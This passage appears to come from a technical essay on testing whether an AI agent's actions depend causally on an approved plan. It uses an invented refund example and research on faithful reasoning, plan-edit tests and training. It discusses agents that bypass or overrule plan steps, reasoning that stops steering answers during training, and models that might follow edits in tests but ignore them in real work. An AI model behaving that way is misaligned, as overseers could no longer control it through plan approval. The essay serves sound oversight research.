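- Probability of necessity (PN): among runs that had the step and refunded $72, the share that would not have refunded $72 without it.
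- Probability of sufficiency (PS): among runs that lacked the step and refunded some other amount, the share that would have refunded $72 with it.
- Probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS): among all runs, the share that would refund $72 with the step and some other amount without it.

Let a be the rate of $72 refunds with the step and b the rate without it. Then:

PNS = a − b

PN = (a − b) / a

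PS = (a − b) / (1 − b)

Nobody can observe these quantities directly, because each run happens either with the step or without it. The formulas rest on two assumptions. The first is that there is no confounding, meaning that whatever decides which plan a run gets does not also affect the refund. This holds by design when a tester assigns the plans, but it may not hold in old logs, for example if the planner mostly left out the fee step for faulty goods, which get a full refund anyway.

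The other assumption is monotonicity, meaning the effect never reverses. Adding the step must never turn a $72 refund into a different amount. An agent that deducted 10% because of the plan and then another 10% because of the page would refund $64.80, which would violate this assumption.

| What the tester adds | a | b | PNS | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3, with the policy line present | 98% | 96% | 2% | 2% | 50% |
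| Step 3, with the policy line deleted | 95% | 4% | 91% | 96% | 95% |
| Step 3 and the policy line together | 98% | 4% | 94% | 96% | 98% |

The step's necessity rises from 2% to 96% when the policy line is removed, so necessity depends on what else the agent can read. A tester who reports either number should also report what the rest of the input contained.

The 50% in the first row is sensitive to small changes in the rates, because it describes only the 4% of runs that go wrong without the step. If the rate with the step were 97% instead of 98%, PS would be 25%.

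Without monotonicity, the experiment gives only ranges. When a is at least as large as b, they are:

(a − b) / a ≤ PN ≤ min(a, 1 − b) / a

(a − b) / (1 − b) ≤ PS ≤ min(a, 1 − b) / (1 − b)

For step 3 with the policy line present, the probability of necessity (PN) is between 2.0% and 4.1%, which is still informative. The probability of sufficiency (PS) could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. For the step and the line together, PN and PS are both above 95%.

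Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied these definitions to the written reasoning of language models in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They started from reasoning that led to the right answer, replaced one step, and had a model rewrite everything after it without repeating the original content. A validation model judged each new version. Because the original reasoning succeeds, a is 1, and PNS is the share of rewritten versions that fail. In one set-up, dropping the steps with low PNS shortened solutions to school word problems from 8.1 steps to 2.0 on average, while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%.

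A test of sufficiency has to start from a case where the result does not occur. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, looked for the shortest opening of a model's reasoning that was enough for the right answer. In six of eight combinations of model and benchmark, the first step alone was enough at least half the time. But their measure starts at one step, so it can include problems that the model could have solved from the question alone.

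### Overdetermination and pre-emption

People ordinarily test whether something caused a result by asking whether the result would have happened without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes it as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases. The test fails when a backup cause would have produced the result on its own. Philosophers distinguish two kinds of such cases.

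In the first case, called overdetermination, an arsonist drops a match in a dry forest just as lightning strikes a tree, and either alone would have burned the forest down. If only one had been absent, the forest would still have burned, so by the but-for test neither caused the fire.

In the second, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim was perfect too, so the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw. This is pre-emption, because Suzy's throw stopped Billy's from having its effect. Nearly everyone says that Suzy broke the bottle, even though her throw fails the but-for test.

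Halpern and Pearl proposed a definition of actual cause, meaning the cause of one particular event, in *Causes and Explanations*. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. In his version, X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. Changing X would have prevented the outcome, if we hold some set of other facts as they actually were.
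3. X contains nothing superfluous. Dropping the match and sneezing is not a cause of the fire if dropping the match is enough.

The second condition handles the case of Suzy and Billy. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so Suzy's throw is a cause. There is no actual fact we could hold fixed that would make whether the bottle breaks depend on Billy's throw. In the forest, no actual fact we could hold fixed would make the fire depend on the lightning alone. The lightning and the match together are the cause, and each is part of it.

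The refund agent could be a case of either pre-emption or overdetermination. If it takes the fee from step 3 and would look on the policy page only if the step were missing, the step pre-empts the page, as Suzy's throw pre-empts Billy's. If it reads the fee in both places and either alone would be enough, the refund is overdetermined. The four rates in the invented example could be the same in both cases, so we can't distinguish the cases by comparing those rates.

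Halpern's method can help when the backup is a visible action. Suppose a shorter plan doesn't tell the agent to read the policy page, and the agent opens the page only when the plan gives no fee. The agent didn't open the page in the original run, so the tester can hold that fact fixed by making the page unavailable, then delete the fee step. If the refund is now wrong, the step was an actual cause of the original $72. In the standard refund plan, the agent always reads the page at step 2, and the log doesn't show whether it took the 10% from the plan or the page.

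### When the plan matters and the refund doesn't change

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes another problem for researchers who switch off parts of a neural network to find out what those parts do. Each event in a chain can depend on the one before it without the last event depending on the first. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but the boulder didn't cause the survival.

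Self-correction works the same way. A 20% fee in step 3 may make the agent check the policy page again, and the refund may depend on that check, but the agent still refunds $72, as it would have under the original plan.

### What can stand in for a deleted step

A trained habit is the hardest backup cause to deal with, because the tester can't delete it from the input. When Liu and colleagues removed the validation phase from the bug-repair plan, the agents solved a few bugs that they had failed to fix under the standard plan, between 1 and 19 per model after allowing for chance. Skipping validation doesn't explain these gains, because the agents still validated their patches in those runs. The best way to guard against this problem is to test a value the agent wouldn't choose out of habit. An agent may deduct 10% without being told to, but it is very unlikely to deduct 15%.

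The task text is easier to handle. The policy page gives the fee, and the customer's message ("I know you keep 10%") or an earlier email in the account might also give it. The tester has to search everything the agent can read, including results from tools it calls only when something is missing.

A later step can also supply the content of a deleted one. If step 5 reads "Email the customer and explain the 10% fee", deleting step 3 removes very little information. The model can also restore the missing content in its own reasoning. Bogdan and colleagues had to account for this when they resampled sentences.

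Backup causes may be rarer within a plan than within a model's reasoning. Zhai and colleagues prove, for a simple model of training, that if the reward depends on correct answers and ignores length, stopping is never the language model's best choice, so its reasoning fills up with repeated checks. A five-step plan that a person must read and approve has less room for repetition. Most of its backups will be in the task and the executor's training.

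### Removing several things at once

Joint removal deletes the step together with its suspected backups. It is the only kind of deletion that shows the 94-point effect in the refund example.

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, used both methods on the mathematical reasoning of five models. They kept only problems that a model usually got wrong without reasoning. Deleting or rewording a single step rarely made a meaningful difference, which they attribute to other steps making up for the change.

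They then looked for a core of steps that the model needed. They cut each piece of reasoning down to the shortest opening that was enough for the right answer, then tried deleting its steps one after another. They kept a deletion only if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and the remaining text was still fairly probable under that model. On average, 18% to 31% of the steps survived, depending on the model and the problems, even though the models could do without almost any single step.

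The main obstacle is the number of combinations. With n candidates for deletion, the input has 2^n versions. At 200 runs per version, five candidates take 6,400 runs (32 versions) and ten take about 205,000 (1,024 versions). Mueller and Nikankin et al. both use greedy search instead, which tests the candidates one at a time and leaves out any the model can do without, so one pass over five candidates takes five tests.

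The result of a greedy search can depend on the order of deletion, as the refund example shows. If the tester deletes step 3 first, the rate barely moves, so the tester leaves the step out. Deleting the policy line then brings the rate down to 4%, so the tester restores the line and concludes that the agent needs the line but not the step. Testing the line first leads to the opposite conclusion. The tester should run the search in more than one order, and treat candidates as backups for each other if the order changes which one the search keeps.

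Using a language model to order the steps worked worse than ordering them at random. When Nikankin and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rank the steps by importance, 31% to 43% of them remained, compared with 22% to 33% when the order was random. A ranking based on the tested model's internal activity did slightly better than random order in nine of ten comparisons.

Removing the fee from both the plan and the policy also makes the task less realistic, because the shop would never have a refund agent work without a stated fee. The 94-point drop shows that the agent needs at least one of the two sources, but not which one it uses when it has both.

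Swaps avoid much of this problem. If the fee in step 3 is changed to 15%, the backup still gives 10%, so it leads to a different refund from the plan's. One edit is enough however many backups there are, as long as they all give 10%. This is also why Li and colleagues found that switching plans had an effect of about 91 points, while removing a plan had an effect of only 6.

But changing the fee in the plan creates a conflict with the page that the original task didn't contain. An agent that takes the fee from the plan when the two agree might take it from the page when they differ. A milder edit adds a detail that the page doesn't mention. Suppose step 3 says to round the fee up to a whole dollar. On a $79 order, 10% is $7.90, so an agent that uses the step refunds $71 and one that uses only the page refunds $71.10. A refund of $71 shows that the agent used step 3, although it could still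 have taken the 10% from the page.

### Reading the results together

Several results together can rule out most explanations of how an executor uses its plan, though no single edit can settle the question. The table below extends the earlier comparison of match and removal to the other edits. "Match" means whether the log produced under the original plan matches that plan. "Page order" means whether the agent opens the policy page first when the plan lists it first. Each amount is clearly the most common refund across repeated runs of the $80 order.

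| Match | Step 3 deleted | "Add the fee" | Page order | 15% fee | Readings that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | $72 | $88 | Follows the plan | $68 | The plan steers the agent, and a backup fills the gap when the step is missing |
| Good | $80 | $88 | Follows the plan | $68 | The plan steers the agent, and either there is no backup or the agent takes the gap to mean that no fee applies |
| Good | $72 | $72 | Follows the plan | $68 | The plan steers the agent, which corrects a step that makes no sense |
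| Good | $72 | $72 | Follows the plan | $72 | The plan sets the order of work, but the agent bypasses step 3 or overrules it |
| Good | $80 | $72 | Follows the plan | $72 | The step prompts the agent to charge a fee, and the page supplies the rate |
| Good | $72 | $72 | Keeps its default | $72 | The agent's default happens to match the plan, or the plan never reached the model |
| Poor | Often fails | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | The plan helps although the agent doesn't carry it out as written, or the edits break the agent's output format |

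A tester who only checks the log and deletes the step can't tell the first, third, fourth and sixth rows apart. The edit to 15% separates the first and third rows from the fourth and sixth, and the page order then separates the fourth from the sixth.

Some rows need one of the follow-up tests described earlier. Removing the fee from the policy page shows whether the agent in the fourth row can use step 3. The same test is the positive control for the sixth row. For the last row, the tester can delete the closing email to check whether any edit at all disrupts the agent's behavior.

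Real results will often be mixed. An agent that pays $68 in 60% of runs and $72 in the rest matches two rows, and it may be using the plan in some runs and the page in others.

### Is an executor following the plan if it would have done the same anyway?

Researchers disagree about whether an agent should get credit for following a plan just because its actions match the plan. Liu and colleagues are wary of giving credit on that basis alone, because the agent may only be repeating a workflow from its training.

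*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) points out the opposite mistake in its own test, which deletes steps from a model's reasoning. If a model has k separate routes to an answer, each sufficient on its own, deleting one step disrupts at most 1/k of them. The answer stays the same, so the reasoning looks "decorative" even if the model did use it to reach the answer. By the same argument, an agent that reads both the plan and the policy, and gets the same fee from each, would look as if it ignored the plan.

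Halpern's definition supports the second view when the agent really did take the fee from the plan, but the result depends on how we describe the case. In one of his examples, an engineer flips a switch and a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. If the description includes only whether each track is blocked, the flip doesn't count as a cause of the arrival. If it also includes which track the train took, the flip does count, because we can hold fixed the fact that the train wasn't on the left-hand track. Halpern has to add an idea about which situations are normal to avoid that result. He also says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one.

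Li and colleagues are more cautious. They write that their comparisons do not "identify latent plan use", and that a large effect from switching plans doesn't mean removing the plan has a large effect that the test missed. If removing the plan changes an agent's first lookup by 6 points, then 6 points is the full effect of removal on that lookup.

Much of the disagreement goes away once we specify what the test is for. Someone investigating a single wrong refund needs the actual cause, which means finding where the agent got its figure on that occasion. An overseer deciding whether plan approval gives any control needs to know whether the agent would have acted differently under a different plan. It doesn't matter to the overseer that the agent would have done the same with no plan, and swapping the plan gives better evidence than deleting it.

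In the invented example, the agent still charges the fee in 96% of runs after step 3 is deleted, so an overseer who wants to waive the fee for one customer can't rely on deleting the step. The plan has to say "refund the full price", and the overseer should first test whether the agent pays $80 when given that plan.

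## Using the test as a training target

If the refund agent keeps deducting 10% whatever step 3 says, its developer can turn the plan-edit test into training. The agent runs the same order under plans with different fees and earns a reward when the refund follows the plan:

reward = 1 if refund = price × (1 − fee in the plan), otherwise 0

On the $80 order, an agent that always pays $72 earns this reward only when the discount in the plan is 10%. The developer could also use preference pairs, as Somov and colleagues did with edited checklists. If the plan's discount were 15%, the pair would rank $68 above $72.

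Ordinary rewards don't push the agent to follow the plan. If every training plan gives the same fee as the policy page, an agent that never reads step 3 still gets the full reward. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) makes the same point about written reasoning, and adds rewards that directly target the reasoning's influence on the answer. Rewarding agreement with the plan has a similar problem. *PilotRL* (2025) trains an executor partly on whether its output agrees in meaning with the current plan step. An executor whose default behaviour already fits most sensible plans can get much of that reward without using them.

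### How LIFT trains on edits

LIFT, the method of Swaroop and colleagues, trains a model on edits to its own reasoning and needs no human labels:

1. The model writes its reasoning and an answer for 1,000 questions from six collections.
2. Software replaces one step with an irrelevant fact. It searches about 350,000 facts and sums, finds the group most similar to the step, and takes the least similar entry in that group. The model rewrites the entry in the style of the original step.
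3. The model continues from the replaced step to a new answer. Software repeats this for every step.
4. Each edit gets a score, which is the drop in the log probability of the original answer.
5. Software keeps the continuations that score between 0.5 and 8.
6. The model trains on the continuations that remain, with more weight on those with higher scores.

The score has the same form as the truncation score described earlier, but the model's input contains a replaced step and a new continuation instead of a shortened text. The model had typically ignored the replacement or corrected itself when the score was below 0.5, and the text was typically incoherent when the score was above 8.

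The training minimises this loss, averaged over the examples:

loss = (Σ ω_t ℓ_t) / (Σ ω_t) + β × (drift from the original model)

Here ℓ_t measures how unlikely word fragment t was under the model, and ω_t is that fragment's weight. The weight is zero for the question and for everything up to and including the replaced step, so the model doesn't learn to write irrelevant facts. The weight is w for the reasoning after the replaced step and ηw for the answer. The value w is the score rescaled to between 0.05 and 1, and η sets how much accuracy counts. The last term penalizes large departures from the model's original predictions.

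In these examples, software appends the correct answer to the higher-scoring continuations, even when the altered reasoning led to a different one. The model therefore often trains on reasoning that has gone wrong, followed by a right answer. These two lessons conflict, which probably explains much of the trade-off between edit score and accuracy. With no weight on answers, Qwen3-8B had an edit score of 3.14 on GSM8K but solved only 39% of the problems, compared with a score of 1.33 and 87% solved at the default weight.

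In the table below, the first figure in each cell is for the same model fine-tuned only on correct final answers, and the second is for the model after LIFT.

| Model and questions | Edit score | Truncation score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 1.16 → 1.71 | 3.95 → 5.32 | 50% → 41% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0.58 → 1.33 | 3.47 → 4.66 | 90% → 87% |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 0.59 → 1.12 | 2.54 → 3.87 | 90% → 90% |
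| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | 0.07 → 0.72 | 0.21 → 0.64 | 77% → 84% |
| Qwen3-8B, StrategyQA | 0.09 → 0.45 | 0.15 → 0.35 | 87% → 91% |
| Qwen3-4B, StrategyQA | 0.03 → 0.58 | 0.15 → 0.48 | 87% → 86% |

Both scores also rose for all three models on a third collection, SVAMP. Swaroop and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy, but Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K does seem to have dropped, because the two reported intervals don't overlap. They also report no comparison with the models before any fine-tuning. Training on final answers alone may have weakened the link between reasoning and answer, in which case LIFT's gain over the original models would be smaller than the reported gain.

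A model trained on inserted facts might become easier to throw off with odd text, which alone would raise its edit score. The truncation score helps to rule out this explanation because it cuts the reasoning short without inserting anything. On StrategyQA, the truncation score rose about two- to threefold while the edit score rose 5- to 18-fold. LIFT therefore changed more than the model's reaction to the kind of edits it trains on, but a good part of the edit score's rise may be specific to those edits. The truncation score is also an imperfect check, because a model that packs its reasoning into fewer steps loses more with each cut. In the published example, the trained model used three steps where the original used four.

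### Opposite plans for the same scene

An irrelevant fact doesn't imply any particular answer, so LIFT rewards any change in the answer. The robot experiments in *Reasoning as a Distribution* instead trained a robot-control model to give a specific response. The model received a plan that specified one of two bowls and an instruction that named neither.

The first set of training demonstrations came from the robot's default behaviour. The scene largely gave away which bowl the robot would take, so the model had little reason to use the plan. The study measures this as redundancy:

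redundancy = 1 − H(y | c) / ln m

H(y | c) is the uncertainty that remains about the choice y after a simple classifier predicts it from c, the model's internal representation of the scene and instruction, and m is the number of options. Redundancy is 1 when the scene determines the choice and 0 when it provides no information about it. For the refund agent, suppose policy pages give 10% or 15% equally often and the plan agrees with the page in 90% of training cases. The remaining uncertainty is 0.325, so redundancy is 1 − 0.325/0.693 = 0.53.

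For the robot's default demonstrations it was 0.47. The researchers then replaced them with pairs that showed opposite choices in the same scene, which brought it down to 0. They trained six versions of the model on each set:

| | Default demonstrations | Paired demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Reached bowl 1 when the plan specified it | 89.7% | 97.4% |
| Reached bowl 2 when the plan specified it | 29.4% | 67.2% |
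| Switching effect | 19.0 points | 64.6 points |
| Drop in grasp rate with the plan input | 25.0 points | 27.4 points |

The first three rows cover only runs in which the robot grasped something. The 89.7% with the default demonstrations is weak evidence that the robot followed the plan, because it also took bowl 1 about 71% of the time when the plan specified bowl 2.

Grasping performance was already 25 points lower with the default demonstrations, and following the plan better reduced it almost no further. Most of the loss seems to come from adding a plan input at all. The researchers suspected that redundancy caused this loss, but removing the redundancy didn't help. Their advance predictions of four effect sizes were all wrong, and they ran the experiments only in simulation.

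On a subset of six tasks, replacing a quarter of the default scenes with paired ones raised the switching effect from 23.6 to 44.4 points, about half the gain from replacing them all. A developer may therefore need conflicting plans in only some training cases. For the refund agent, the closest equivalents to the two bowls are choices the task leaves open, such as which page to read first. Training on fees that contradict the policy page is riskier because it also teaches the agent to disregard the policy.

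### What a high score means after training

Training an agent on this test makes a high score on it weaker evidence that the plan steers the agent, because the agent may have learned to respond only to the kinds of edits it was trained on. One of the models that Wu, Kapur and colleagues trained on artificial errors still missed most natural ones, which is good evidence that this can happen.

Models can also learn to rely on an accidental cue that correlates with the reward. In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to rate image quality and added a neutral sentence to each prompt. For about 90% of the training images, the sentence appeared eight times if the image was good and once if it was poor. The model's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.89 while that pattern held, but at only 0.59 when the researchers reversed it. A model trained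 with random repetitions stayed at about 0.82 in both cases. If edited plans always arrive with a particular covering message, an executor could likewise learn to follow the plan only when it sees that message.

Some training carries over to new manipulations. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems without hints, then tested it with wrong hints in the prompt. They kept the usual reward for right answers but let only the written reasoning directly shape the changes to the model. The model followed wrong hints about as often as one with ordinary training. When it followed one, the hint appeared in its reasoning around 90% of the time. In the ordinary model, this became rarer as training went on.

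The agent may also have learned to obey harmful edits, and LIFT's results are some evidence for this. Qwen3-4B solves 90% of the GSM8K problems, so its original answer is usually right. After LIFT, an irrelevant fact made that answer about 3.1 times less likely on average, compared with 1.8 times for the comparison model. LIFT counts this as greater faithfulness, but it also means that errors in the reasoning do more damage. This is to be expected, because the lower cut-off of 0.5 removes most cases of self-correction from the training data. Swaroop and colleagues didn't test dangerous steps, such as sending a refund to a stranger's card, so we can only guess whether an executor trained this way would carry them out.

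A trained executor might respond to edits in tests and ignore them in real work, but this too is conjecture. Swaroop and colleagues warn that a model could appear more faithful than it is, and recommend human review or independent validation where safety is critical. To treat tests differently, the executor would need to recognise edited plans. Some models can detect inserted text, but in the earlier experiments this had little bearing on whether they returned to their usual answer.

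### Keeping the test informative

The developer can keep some types of edit out of training altogether. A new fee, such as 20%, is a weak check on an agent that trained on 5%, 15% and 25%, because the edit is of the same type. The refund plan could have this division:

| Edit | Used in | Response that earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| Fee changed to 5%, 15% or 25%, with no figure on the policy page | Training | The refund matches the plan |
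| "Add the 10% restocking fee" | Training | The agent asks, or corrects the step and reports it |
| Policy page first, then the order | Testing only | The agent opens the policy page first |
| Text message instead of email | Testing only | The customer gets a text message |
| Refund to a card that isn't on the order | Testing only | The agent refuses or asks |

If the figure is removed from the policy page, the agent learns to take the fee from the plan without learning to override the policy. The training also needs some edits that the agent should object to, because otherwise it will always reward obedience. A reward based on LIFT's filter would discard the runs in which the agent objects. It would be better to give those runs full reward, but only when the plan contains an error, since otherwise the agent could earn the reward by questioning every plan.

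The final score should use a measure that the agent didn't train on. If the reward depended on the refund amount, the tester can score the first lookup or the choice of message instead. The model's probability for each amount may also reveal a weak preference for 10% even when it gives the correct $68 refund. Once the developer uses results from a held-out edit to choose between training runs, that edit is no longer held out, so the developer should save a few types of edit for the end.

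Jia, Benton and Easley avoided part of the problem by changing how the model learns from its reward. They did not reward the model for how it responded to edits, so the edits could still be used as a test.

### Testing checkpoints during training

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as training goes on. Running the same plan edits on each one can show whether dependence on the plan is rising or falling. These figures are invented:

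| Checkpoint | Log matches the plan | $72 under the 10% plan | $68 under the 15% plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 85% | 80% | 75% |
| Middle | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Late | 98% | 99% | 10% |

The agent gets better at its job and its log matches the plan more closely, while the fee in the plan loses nearly all its influence. Without the last column, the developer would see only improvement. The late checkpoint might be bypassing or overruling step 3, so the developer also needs to run each checkpoint with no figure on the policy page.

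No one appears to have published a measurement of this kind for an executor with an approved plan. Liu and colleagues compared finished models, and Somov and colleagues tested models before and after training. Several related experiments, however, suggest that such a divergence is possible.

The clearest comes from Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*. They trained GPT-2, a small and old model, on puzzles about which of two places can be reached through a network of links. Training gradually replaced the model's written reasoning with internal steps that nobody can read. At each checkpoint, they changed one link in 405 puzzles so that the other place became the right answer, and measured:

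responsiveness = P(new answer on the edited puzzle | right answer on the original puzzle)

Over ten passes through the training data, accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6% while responsiveness fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. At a late checkpoint, the model correctly answered 97% of edited puzzles whose answer stayed the same, but only 21% of those whose answer changed. These edits changed the problem itself rather than a plan, so repeating the original answer was wrong whenever the correct answer had changed.

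The checkpoints also helped to identify why responsiveness fell. It fell when training replaced another written step with an internal one, and when Jin and colleagues postponed that replacement, it fell correspondingly later. Training the internal steps to predict the start of the content they replaced raised final responsiveness from 10% to 30%. With a second training method, responsiveness was low from the start, and testing only the final models couldn't have distinguished this from a loss during training.

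Jia, Benton and Easley came closer to testing for bypass. They trained a small model on arithmetic with a hint in the prompt that was right 75% of the time. At successive points in training, they changed the hint either in the prompt or in the model's reasoning, and compared how far each change shifted the answer:

balance = (shift from reasoning − shift from prompt) / (shift from reasoning + shift from prompt)

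With ordinary training, the balance became increasingly negative, meaning the answer depended more on the prompt and less on the reasoning. With three of the four alternative training methods, the balance stayed near or above zero.

Li, Zhu and their colleagues compared models before and after training, with the image fixed and the written reasoning swapped for reasoning about another image. The table shows how closely the ratings then followed human ratings of each image:

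| Model | Correlation with the actual image | Correlation with the other image |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, before training | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 7 billion parameters, after training | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| 32 billion parameters, before training | −0.04 | 0.58 |
| 32 billion parameters, after training | 0.39 | 0.67 |

The smaller model largely stopped following its reasoning, even though the reasoning had improved. When the untrained 7-billion-parameter model used the trained model's reasoning about the right image, its correlation with human ratings rose from 0.60 to 0.88. An executor that also writes its own plans could likewise come to write better plans while depending on them less.

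The decline isn't universal. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) edited reasoning steps in tasks that models have to work through in sequence. Reliance on the steps grew with capability and then levelled off, and training after the initial stage did not drive this pattern. Early checkpoints were too weak for the study to measure their reliance.

A mismatch between a model's answers and its written reasoning can also be temporary. In small models learning to compare and sort, *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) found that right answers with wrong reasoning became common partway through training and then became rare. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) checked a model every 50 training iterations and found that its answers improved while its written reasoning became less correct. Neither result comes from editing the reasoning, so they show a mismatch but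 don't show that the answers stopped depending on the reasoning.

Testing 40 orders under two plans, with five runs each at ten checkpoints, takes 4,000 runs. The developer can reduce that number by testing most often around changes in the training method. In the experiments by Jin and colleagues, responsiveness held steady for the six extra passes before the postponed replacement and fell in the first pass after it.
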